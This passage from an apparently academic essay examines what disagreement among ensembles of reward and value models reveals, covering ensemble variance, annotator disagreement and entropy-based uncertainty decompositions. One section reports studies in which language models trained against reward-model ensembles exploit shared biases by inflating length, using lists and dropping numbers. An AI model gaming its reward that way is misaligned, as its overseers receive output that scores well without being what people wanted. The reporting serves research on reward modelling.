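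The remaining variance can arise even when the models agree about which response is better, since leads of 1 and 4 differ in size but have the same sign. The unanimity test depends only on the sign. A larger variance also doesn't mean that a case is harder. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists results on the same benchmark for eleven models, all of which are less accurate on Chat-Hard than on Chat. Yet the leads in the ten-model study vary less on Chat-Hard. A likely explanation is that leads are smaller when two responses are hard to tell apart, which leaves less room for them to vary.

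Calling the ten models "independently trained" also overstates their independence. Banerjee and colleagues trained one full model, froze it, and trained ten small scoring layers on top of it, so only 20,480 weights differed across the whole ensemble. Ten models with separate pretraining would probably have disagreed more.

Even these near-copies gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman, which isn't a contested moral question. A companion paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), attributes such variation to small preference datasets and randomness in training. It adds diversity of opinion as a third cause when people or AI systems supply scores directly, but diversity of opinion can't by itself explain why models trained on identical labels differ.

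### Does a large spread predict a mistake?

If disagreement within an ensemble reflects model uncertainty, its members should disagree most where they are most likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on a different random half of the summary comparisons. They first tested whether the ensemble's disagreement could identify useful comparisons for humans to label. Training on 4,096 comparisons selected this way gave no significant improvement over training on randomly selected ones.

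To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each label, which human data don't provide. So they trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained a new ensemble on labels drawn at random from those predictions and measured how far its own predictions were from the truth on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the members always disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble was further off.) Even at its best, then, the ensemble's variance accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The later results with different pretraining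 seeds are consistent with this.

Newer experiments have used bigger models or more varied training data, with somewhat better results. Lou and colleagues built an ensemble of three 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds, and report that predictions with low uncertainty are far more reliable. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models on separate sets of prompts, with a language model as the judge instead of people. They sorted 37,614 new comparisons into ten equal groups by how much the five models disagreed. The ensemble's average verdict matched the judge 92.0 percent of the time in the group with the least disagreement and 59.4 percent in the group with the most. Given a random wrong verdict and a random right one, the models disagreed more on the wrong one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.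 This figure isn't directly comparable with Gleave and Irving's correlation, which used the size of errors rather than whether a verdict was right.

A further experiment by Formenti and colleagues makes the signal look less dependable. They trained one language model to write responses that would cause little disagreement in the ensemble, and another to write alternatives that would cause as much as possible. The average variance on the resulting pairs was almost three times that on pairs from the same language models before this training, but the ensemble was wrong on 19.4 percent of the new pairs, compared with 34.3 percent of the old ones. Disagreement still helped to locate errors within the new pairs. The ensemble was wrong on 29.7 percent of those with variance above a high threshold, though about half of all its errors fell below it. So the same variance can correspond to different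 error rates in different kinds of cases. A builder who chose a threshold using comparisons of chatbot replies couldn't assume that it also works for comparisons of societies.

### Unanimous mistakes

Members of an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. In the experiment by Formenti and colleagues, the ensemble still got 8 percent of verdicts wrong in the group with the least disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found more extreme cases when they trained language models to score well with an ensemble of five reward models pretrained with different seeds.

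The assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the posts, although people had preferred only slightly longer summaries. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members of the ensemble produced similar changes. Averaging the members' scores couldn't remove these habits because all the members rewarded them.

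Ensembles tend to disagree usefully about cases near the boundary between a yes and a no, but too little about cases far from anything in the training data. If the two-feature example had a third feature, the length of the society's description, and labelers slightly favored longer descriptions, every member would learn a positive weight for length, whatever its seed. Every member would then give a high score to a society with an enormously long description. Similarly, if labelers tended to favor societies described in modern terms, five models might all rank a later society above an earlier one because of the vocabulary, and the change would then count as progress under the unanimity test.

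### The influence of the base model

The members of an ensemble can also start from different base models, which are pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of base model can affect a reward model's apparent values. The study compared how ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models, scored possible answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. An earlier test had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. One gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love".

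Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models, one on each base, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the pair narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. Even then, a gap remained between each of the two models and a third built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of base models. These results concern one-word answers, which may be a poor guide to how the models would score whole societies.

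The difference between Llama and Gemma is systematic, recurring across model versions and sizes. Changing only the fine-tuning seed seems to affect a model's overall pattern of values less. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that language models retrained with three different seeds showed the same broad pattern of political agreement, although individual answers could differ.

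A value model that favors freedom and one that favors relationships may disagree about assisted dying even though both were trained to fit the same labels. Their difference tends to shrink as labels accumulate, as we'd expect if the labels had left the matter open and pretraining had settled it, so we should be wary of treating the disagreement as a clash between moral outlooks. The builder's choice of base model therefore affects the result of a unanimity test. Five models built on Llama might all approve of a change that gives individuals more freedom, while a mixture of Llama and Gemma models might split.

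### Predicting annotators and predicting idealized people

These experiments concern how well a model predicts what annotators, or a stand-in for them, would say, and not what the annotators would value after idealization. To see how the two come apart, write the later society's lead on model $i$ as

$$g_i = g + b + e_i,$$

where $g$ is the lead that would best predict annotators' choices, $b$ is the error that all the members share, and $e_i$ is the error peculiar to model $i$. The difference between two members is

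$$g_i - g_j = e_i - e_j.$$

The shared error cancels, so mistakes that all the models make do not affect the spread. If $h$ is the lead according to some idealization of the annotators, the distance $h - g$ is also the same for every model, so the spread contains no information about it either. More labels of the right kind would shrink $e_i$, and perhaps $b$, but they would bring the models closer to $g$, not to $h$.

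An ensemble of value models can agree on a question that has no determinate answer, and it can split over one that does. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer the society that allows assisted dying. With plenty of data, every model gives that society a lead of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, so the ensemble is unanimous. But the annotators may never have heard the best arguments against the change, and some of their admissible idealizations might accept those arguments while others reject them, which would leave the question without a determinate answer. Now suppose annotators split 52 to 48 because many of them wrongly believe that the law has no safeguards. The best-fitting lead is only 0.08, and small errors from the seeds could easily make some models' leads positive and others negative. Yet every admissible idealization might approve of the law once it included the facts about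 the safeguards, in which case the question would have a determinate answer despite the models' disagreement.

Even a prediction of what annotators would say can be interpreted in more than one way. Formenti and colleagues note that a predicted preference of 70 percent can describe the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one option. They argue that, for normative purposes, it should instead express how confident a single decision maker is that she prefers that option. Neither interpretation covers what anyone would prefer after learning more or reflecting longer.

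Someone might object that seeds do resemble idealizations in one respect. A seed often determines the order in which a model sees its training examples, and the order of a person's experiences may determine what her idealized self values, as with Anna, the nurse whose two possible selves disagree about assisted dying. Perhaps models trained with different seeds represent different ways human values could develop.

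The models' disagreement only weakly resembles the one between Anna's two selves. Each self has a claim to represent her values because it results from improving her information and reflection, but there is no similar reason to prefer one random set of starting weights to another. More evidence should also resolve the models' disagreement. With enough labels on assisted dying itself, they should converge on the share of annotators who approve of it, regardless of seed, whereas Anna's two selves already have all the relevant information and still disagree.

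## Is disagreement in the human labels noise or a real difference in values?

Suppose that 60 percent of the labels on assisted dying favor it, and that the value models have learned this share correctly. The split could be label noise, if nearly all the annotators approve but many misread the question or clicked the wrong button. It could be label variation, a stable difference between people's considered judgments, if 60 percent firmly approve, 40 percent firmly object, and they would give the same answers next week. Or most annotators might be torn and have picked an answer only because the form required one, in which case the conflict is within each person rather than between people.

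If each annotator answers once, the labels look the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again would help, but a changed answer isn't always a mistake. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gave people the same choices between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided. In the qualitative study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter. Others wanted more information about the patients. Someone who fills such gaps with different assumptions on different days can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake or changing their values.

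Whether a label counts as an error also depends on the instructions. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022 between asking annotators for their own beliefs and prescribing one belief for everyone to apply. When a belief is prescribed, an annotator who departs from it has made a mistake by definition. A developer could therefore remove most disagreement about assisted dying from the labels by telling annotators to follow a medical association's guidelines, but this wouldn't settle whether the guidelines are right.

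### Why annotators disagree about AI responses

Most preference datasets don't show how much annotators disagreed, because they contain only one label per pair of responses or a combined label. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and judged one response slightly or significantly better, or chose a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. The first published version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

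Zhang and colleagues say that preferences diverge on a pair of responses if annotators preferred different ones, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with larger disagreements weighted more heavily.

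The researchers read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of annotator disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
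| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the AI can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying compared with refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal compared with another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. The last category of causes covers mistakes in the AI's responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. It doesn't cover annotators clicking the wrong button, which leaves no trace in the text. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reasonable cause of disagreement will usually find one. The three researchers who assigned causes to a fresh set of pairs also agreed only moderately, with a kappa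 just under 0.6 for each dataset.

The study is also weak evidence about moral values. A disagreement about length may disappear once we say who the answer is for, since a short answer suits a reader in a hurry and a long one suits a student. When a prompt has several valid interpretations, the annotators may have answered different questions. The disagreements about safety and refusals are closer to moral disagreements. In one MultiPref example, a user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response listed some, and the other said there were none.

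*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) has a smaller set of labels that gives better evidence about moral disagreement. Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. They agreed closely on which option was better for the person described (the friend, in this example), with a kappa of 0.92, but much less on what should be done, with a kappa of 0.32. Careless annotators would presumably have disagreed often on both questions, so carelessness can't explain much of the difference. Some of it may still come from hesitation, since a person who finds a dilemma hard might answer differently on another day.

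### Reward models can hide the disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't preserve this information, because they don't learn which questions divide people. The team trained some Bradley–Terry models on the majority's label for each pair of responses and others on every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its preferred response winning, on pairs it hadn't seen in training.

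| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Training on all the labels, including dissenting votes, made the models less confident, as we would expect. But confidence fell almost as much on pairs that people agreed about as on pairs they disagreed about. In MultiPref, both models were most confident about the pairs where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

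An ensemble of such models can therefore be unanimous about a question that divides people. Perfectly trained models would be unanimous too, but if only 60 percent of annotators approved of assisted dying, the models would score the later society only about 0.4 higher. From that small gap, the user could at least see that opinion was divided. With standard reward models, the size of the gap isn't a reliable sign of this.

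Language models that judge responses in place of people have the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner for 73.8 percent of the diverging pairs, compared with 73.1 percent of the pairs that people agreed about. They also looked at 21 prompts from the WildBench benchmark where some responses complied with the request and others refused. The benchmark's judge always preferred compliance.

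### Learning how much people differ

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by training a model to predict a range of scores for each response. It treats the score of response $A$ as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, where the variance represents how much annotators differ. The lead of $A$ over $B$ is then also normally distributed:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

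The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to give similar scores to similar responses. If $A$'s score minus $B$'s is between −0.5 and 0.5, the pair counts as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference for $A$, and a larger difference counts as a significant preference. The same cut-offs, with negative signs, apply to preferences for $B$. The model is trained to match the proportions of annotators who gave each label.

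Suppose $A$ has an average lead of 1 on two questions. On the first, the standard deviation of the lead across people is 0.5, and almost nobody prefers $B$. On the second, it is 2, so about 23 percent of people prefer $B$, and about 11 percent significantly prefer it. A model that outputs only the average lead would give 1 for both questions, even though people disagree much more on the second.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model detects divided opinion. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen pair that divided the annotators as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they agreed about. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For standard reward models, the researchers treated a small lead as the sign of divided opinion. The ones they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49,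 slightly worse than guessing.

The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best score on each dataset was about 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. An earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) also represents scores as distributions, but it ignores ties and the strength of preferences. It scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, and was noticeably worse at predicting which response people preferred.

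These are useful improvements, but a detector that scores 0.615 still puts the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten. Even a perfect detector would show only that the labels varied. If many annotators misread a question, their labels could vary as much as if they held opposing values.

### What a prediction of 50–50 means

Baan and colleagues point out that researchers read a model's probabilities in two ways. A 50–50 prediction might mean the model's answer is as likely to be wrong as right, so the user shouldn't trust it. It might also mean that half of people would give each answer, in which case the prediction could be exactly right.

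Calibration, the usual test of a model's probabilities, doesn't distinguish disagreement among people from the model's own uncertainty. It checks whether, for example, predictions made with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time. Suppose a model predicts 50–50 for 100 pairs of societies. In one case, people are evenly divided about every pair. In the other, everyone prefers the first society in 50 pairs and the second in the other 50, but the model can't predict which pairs are which. If we check the model against one person's answer to each pair, its guesses will be right about half the time in both cases, so it will count as well calibrated either way. To tell the cases apart, we would need several people's answers to the same pair.

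Baan and colleagues recommend using a model's predicted probabilities to represent differences between people, and a separate method to estimate whether the model is mistaken. They acknowledge that representing these differences is difficult because few datasets have enough good labels for each item, nobody knows how many would be enough, and reasonable variation is hard to separate from noise. A single distribution can also misrepresent the groups within a population.

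*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that shows this last problem. Overall, 49 percent of respondents favored keeping the special privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples), and 48 percent favored treating everyone equally. But 73 percent of Malay respondents favored the privileges, while 65 percent of those from East Malaysia favored equal treatment. Random errors wouldn't vary this much with ethnicity and region, so at least part of the division must be label variation.

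### When several answers are acceptable

Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single best response can also hide agreement. They gave Malaysian participants questions about religion, language, work and other topics, with three AI responses to each. Participants could accept any number of the responses and had to explain each rating. The final data cover 20 people and 107 questions, and three people rated the responses to each question.

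For 85 of the questions (79 percent), more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three raters. On these questions, a developer who kept only the most popular response would have discarded another with majority support. In one case, the most popular response gave practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, but two of the three raters also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against a person's career.

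The 79 percent figure doesn't by itself show that people shared a considered view about what was acceptable. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they rated. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, we would expect about 80 percent of the questions to have two or more responses with majority support. A stricter count gives a little more evidence of real consensus. All three raters accepted at least two of the same responses for 21.5 percent of the questions, compared with about 18 percent expected by chance. The written reasons are better evidence, because they show what people valued in the responses that a single-winner rule would have discarded.

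Accepting two answers is also different from being unable to rank them, because someone could find both acceptable and still think one is clearly better. An ensemble trained on comparisons might then correctly favor the better answer without showing that most people would accept either.

### What forced choices erase

Chua and colleagues argue that making annotators choose a single option can create the agreement it appears to measure. A forced choice also leaves no way to report that two options are incommensurable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look less than fully rational to an AI system that learns from her choices. She may choose at random and reverse herself when she sees the same options again, so her judgment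 that they can't be ranked enters the data as noise.

Suppose a labeler thinks that the society that allows assisted dying better respects patients' choices, that the society that doesn't better protects vulnerable people, and that nothing settles which matters more. If she chooses between them at random many times, the best-fitting lead is 0. The lead would also be 0 for a labeler who thinks the two societies are exactly equally good, or for one who isn't reading the descriptions.

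Forced choices can also make undecided labelers appear to agree. If every labeler is undecided and breaks the tie by choosing the longer description, the labels will be unanimous. Models trained on those labels will probably agree too, even though no labeler thought either society was better.

Offering a tie option helps, but people may use it for several reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with more specific options, including that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the patients are too similar, and that more information is needed.

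The study compared eight models from 2024 and early 2025 with people who had answered the same questions about which patient should get a kidney in earlier research. When there was no option to abstain, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6.3 percent of the time. This difference alone isn't surprising, because the human figure combines many people's answers, while each model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly. The results with a coin-flip option are more informative, because a single person can also be undecided. People used this option in most of the scenarios, but the models hardly used it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it the most of any model, chose it much less often than people did.

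Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on decisions by 132 people, including their coin flips. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came where the participant had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the participant had flipped. Some of these misses may have been unavoidable. If two people see the same patients and only one is undecided, a model that knows nothing about the people can't match both.

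A further test used scenarios that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be controversial. The models chose the same patient as most people when one patient was better on every feature, and human agreement in those cases was typically above 90 percent. In several of the controversial scenarios, most models chose the patient that most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list. An ensemble of these models could therefore largely agree on some of the questions that divide people most.

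### Disagreement among people may not survive idealization

Even if we knew exactly how people differ now, we wouldn't know how they would differ after idealization. Suppose annotators disagree about whether a patient's expected working hours should affect who gets a kidney. Some treat working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant, as one participant in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* did, and others think it is wrong to judge patients by how much they work. If both groups knew each patient's quality of life directly, they might agree that working hours don't matter. Their original disagreement would then have come from missing information, even though it was stable and sincere.

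Annotators who agree at first can also come to disagree on reflection. All of them might initially give priority to patients with children. After considering their reasons, some might decide that this treats childless people's lives as less valuable, while others remain convinced that the children's needs come first. Admissible idealizations could then differ on a question on which the original labels were unanimous.

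In a study by Shafiei and colleagues, three annotators decided what should be done in each dilemma, then decided again after reading a negative consequence of each option. Agreement rose only slightly, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36, so the extra information did little to resolve the disagreement. This is limited evidence about the effect of information, because the study was small and a short description of one bad consequence per option is much less than full information.

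Even if a disagreement between people survived idealization, the question could still have a determinate answer for each of them. Under idealizing subjectivism, suppose every admissible idealization of one annotator approved of assisted dying and every admissible idealization of another objected. Each annotator would then have a determinate answer relative to her own values. The question would be indeterminate only relative to a shared standard, such as one that counted both annotators' idealized values.

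## Can standard uncertainty measures tell the three readings apart?

Machine-learning researchers usually divide an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts, one for noise in the data and one for the models' ignorance. Neither part corresponds to moral indeterminacy, and in practice the two are often hard to tell apart. A builder who computed both for the assisted-dying question therefore might not learn whether to clean up the labels or collect more of them.

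### The entropy decomposition

Let $p_i$ be the probability, according to model $i$, that a person would prefer the later society. Entropy measures how uncertain such a prediction is. For a choice between two options, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and a 50–50 prediction has the maximum of 1 bit. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $n$ models' predictions, then

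$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + I.$$

Suppose we pick one of the models at random and then draw an answer from its prediction. The left side is our uncertainty about the answer if we don't know which model we picked. The average entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know. The difference, $I$, is the mutual information between the model and the answer, or how much we learn about the answer by finding out which model we picked. It is 0 when all the models give the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

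Researchers usually call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the usual reasoning. If each model is unsure of the answer, knowing which model is correct would still leave us unsure, so the uncertainty must come from the data. If the models disagree, we don't know which is correct, and more data should rule some of them out.

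The table applies the formula to three ensembles of five models, with the results in bits.

| Predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| 0.77, 0.69, 0.57, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.888 | 0.108 |

The first two ensembles have the same average prediction, 0.6, and so the same total entropy, but all the uncertainty counts as noise in the first and as model uncertainty in the second. The third ensemble is the earlier three–two split, with each model's lead converted to a probability. Its models disagree about which society is better, but about 89 percent of its uncertainty counts as noise because none of them is close to certain.

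Mutual information also doesn't show whether a change would pass the unanimity test. If three models give 0.99 and two give 0.55, they all favor the later society, but their mutual information is 0.247 bits, more than twice that of the three–two split. If three models give 0.51 and two give 0.49, the test finds a split, but the mutual information is less than 0.001 bits.

### The same numbers from ignorance and indeterminacy

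Suppose five models learned from comparisons that included nothing like assisted dying. Their random seeds differed, so three overconfidently give a probability of 1 and two overconfidently give 0. There is a fact about what people would say, and more labels on assisted dying would bring the models closer to it.

Now suppose five well-trained models each represent a different admissible idealization and correctly predict, with certainty, what people would prefer after it. People would prefer the later society after three of the idealizations and the earlier one after the other two. The predictions are again 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the formula again gives 0.971 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even though no model has made a mistake.

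The result has to be the same because the five probabilities are the formula's only input. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that these quantities depend on the predictions, not on how they were produced. Label noise could also produce this pattern. If each model had learned from a different labeler, and two labelers had clicked the wrong button, the formula would count their mistakes as model uncertainty.

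Average entropy can be high for reasons other than noise. If labelers preferred the later society in 60 percent of the training comparisons, five models that had learned nothing relevant to assisted dying might all default to 0.6. The formula would then count their shared lack of knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty.

The two labels even swap when the members of an ensemble represent something other than models, such as clarified versions of a question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, mention a user who asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. A system could write several clarified versions of the question and answer each one, and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach of this kind. Disagreement between the answers reflects ambiguity in the question, so researchers call the mutual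 information aleatoric and the average entropy epistemic. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses the labels the same way.

Each idealization is one way to make "what people value" precise, so an ensemble of idealizations resembles a set of clarified questions. Under this convention, the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 would be entirely aleatoric. But nothing settles which admissible idealization a question about moral progress refers to, whereas the user can say which country she meant.

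### The label depends on how people use the ensemble

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that whether disagreement is epistemic depends on what the modeler plans to do with the ensemble. They derive the usual terms from a measure called subjective risk. To compute it, we draw outcomes from a model's own prediction and penalize the model for outcomes that are improbable in reality. If the true probability is $p^*$, the average penalty across the ensemble, with a logarithmic loss, is

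$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_i\log_2 p^*+(1-p_i)\log_2(1-p^*)\Big] = D(\bar p\,\|\,p^*) + I + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

The term $D(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)$ is the bias, which is 0 if the average prediction is correct and grows as that prediction moves away from the truth. The other two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose a developer will deploy one of the five models but hasn't decided which. The disagreement then describes her uncertainty about which predictions she will use, and $I$ counts as epistemic. If she instead deploys the average of all five as a single predictor, she has no model left to choose, and the disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric. The total penalty is the same in both cases. For the predictions 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the whole 0.971 bits would change from epistemic to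 aleatoric without any change in the models.

Alamri and colleagues also analyze how an averaged ensemble would perform across different training sets. In that analysis, disagreement between members is subtracted from the ensemble's error, and they describe it as beneficial diversity. This fits the earlier finding that averaging reward models with different seeds helps choose better summaries.

The unanimity test neither selects one model nor averages them. Believing that one model is correct and the others are failed attempts to match it is a reason to call their disagreement epistemic. Someone who considers the models equally good standards doesn't have that reason, or any reason to treat their average as a prediction.

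The bias term is a further difficulty because it depends on $p^*$. When the models predict what people would say, $p^*$ is the share of people who would prefer the later society. If that share is 0.9, the ensembles 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 both have a bias of 0.449 bits, which neither of the other terms measures. If the models are supposed to estimate the correct moral verdict and the question is indeterminate, no correct verdict exists to serve as $p^*$, so the bias is undefined rather than unknown.

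### Disputes about what the numbers measure

Some researchers doubt that mutual information measures ignorance at all. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022) identify incoherencies in the standard measures and question whether total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a learner that has ruled out all but two hypotheses about a yes-or-no question. One hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0, and the other gives it a probability of 1. If the two are equally plausible, the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value, because the hypotheses disagree completely. Under Wimmer and colleagues' axioms, the learner has almost no epistemic uncertainty, because only two hypotheses are left. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how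 far a case is from the training data, so they couldn't classify the example without knowing what the learner had seen.

A learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible knows much less than this one, but its mutual information is only 0.279 bits. Mutual information measures how strongly the remaining hypotheses conflict, not how many there are. The same is true for value models. Suppose we had excluded every inadmissible idealization and had nothing left to learn about the others. If the admissible ones still gave opposite verdicts on assisted dying, the mutual information would be close to its maximum.

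Researchers also disagree about what aleatoric uncertainty means. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. Some error will remain however much data we collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others disagree because a curve would. Similarly, a value model that scores societies by two features could make errors that more labels wouldn't fix but a third feature would.

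### Why the two numbers often move together

Even when researchers agree on the definitions, the two estimates may contain nearly the same information. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. None produced two estimates that each tracked only one source of uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in that study. The two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting images unlike the training data, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and at predicting noise in human annotations, which is supposed to be an aleatoric one. Some of this correlation could be real, since photographs that confuse people may also be unusual. But a high epistemic estimate alone wouldn't show that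 people would agree about the image. These results come from image classifiers, and the correlation could be weaker for value models.

Part of the connection between mutual information and average entropy is arithmetic. Christensen and colleagues show that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of the two. If five models all give probabilities of 0 or 1, they can agree, split four to one or split three to two, so the mutual information must be 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits. A positive value below 0.722 requires at least one model to give a probability between 0 and 1, which also raises the average entropy.

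Suppose four models give a probability of 1 and the fifth gives 0.9. The mutual information is 0.048 bits and the average entropy is 0.094 bits, so about two thirds of the uncertainty counts as noise, even though four of the models have zero entropy. Along the boundary of the possible combinations of these two measures, the average entropy is at most $1/N$ bits for an ensemble of $N$ models, which is 0.2 bits for five models and 0.02 bits for fifty. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the two measures as independent when the average entropy is below this limit. They prove where the boundary lies for choices between two options, such as two societies, and conjecture that a similar result holds for more than two.

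Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. As the models grew, they became more accurate and more confident, and the epistemic share of their total uncertainty fell to about 20 percent. Adding members to an ensemble raised this share, but small ensembles tend to underestimate the mutual information, so some increase is expected. The researchers think the boundary is only one cause of the falling share in larger models.

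If reward models behave similarly, a builder who replaced five small ones with five large ones might see less of the uncertainty labeled epistemic. This wouldn't show that the remaining disagreement came from the labelers, who hadn't changed.

### Where the separation works

Researchers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by estimating them from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that classify text in two steps. Given a restaurant review, for example, a model first predicts features that people can understand, such as whether the service was good, and then uses them to predict the overall rating.

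In the main experiments, each model had five small components that predicted the features separately. The researchers used the variance among these predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, they trained another output to predict how much human annotators disagreed. The table gives rank correlations for the versions built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

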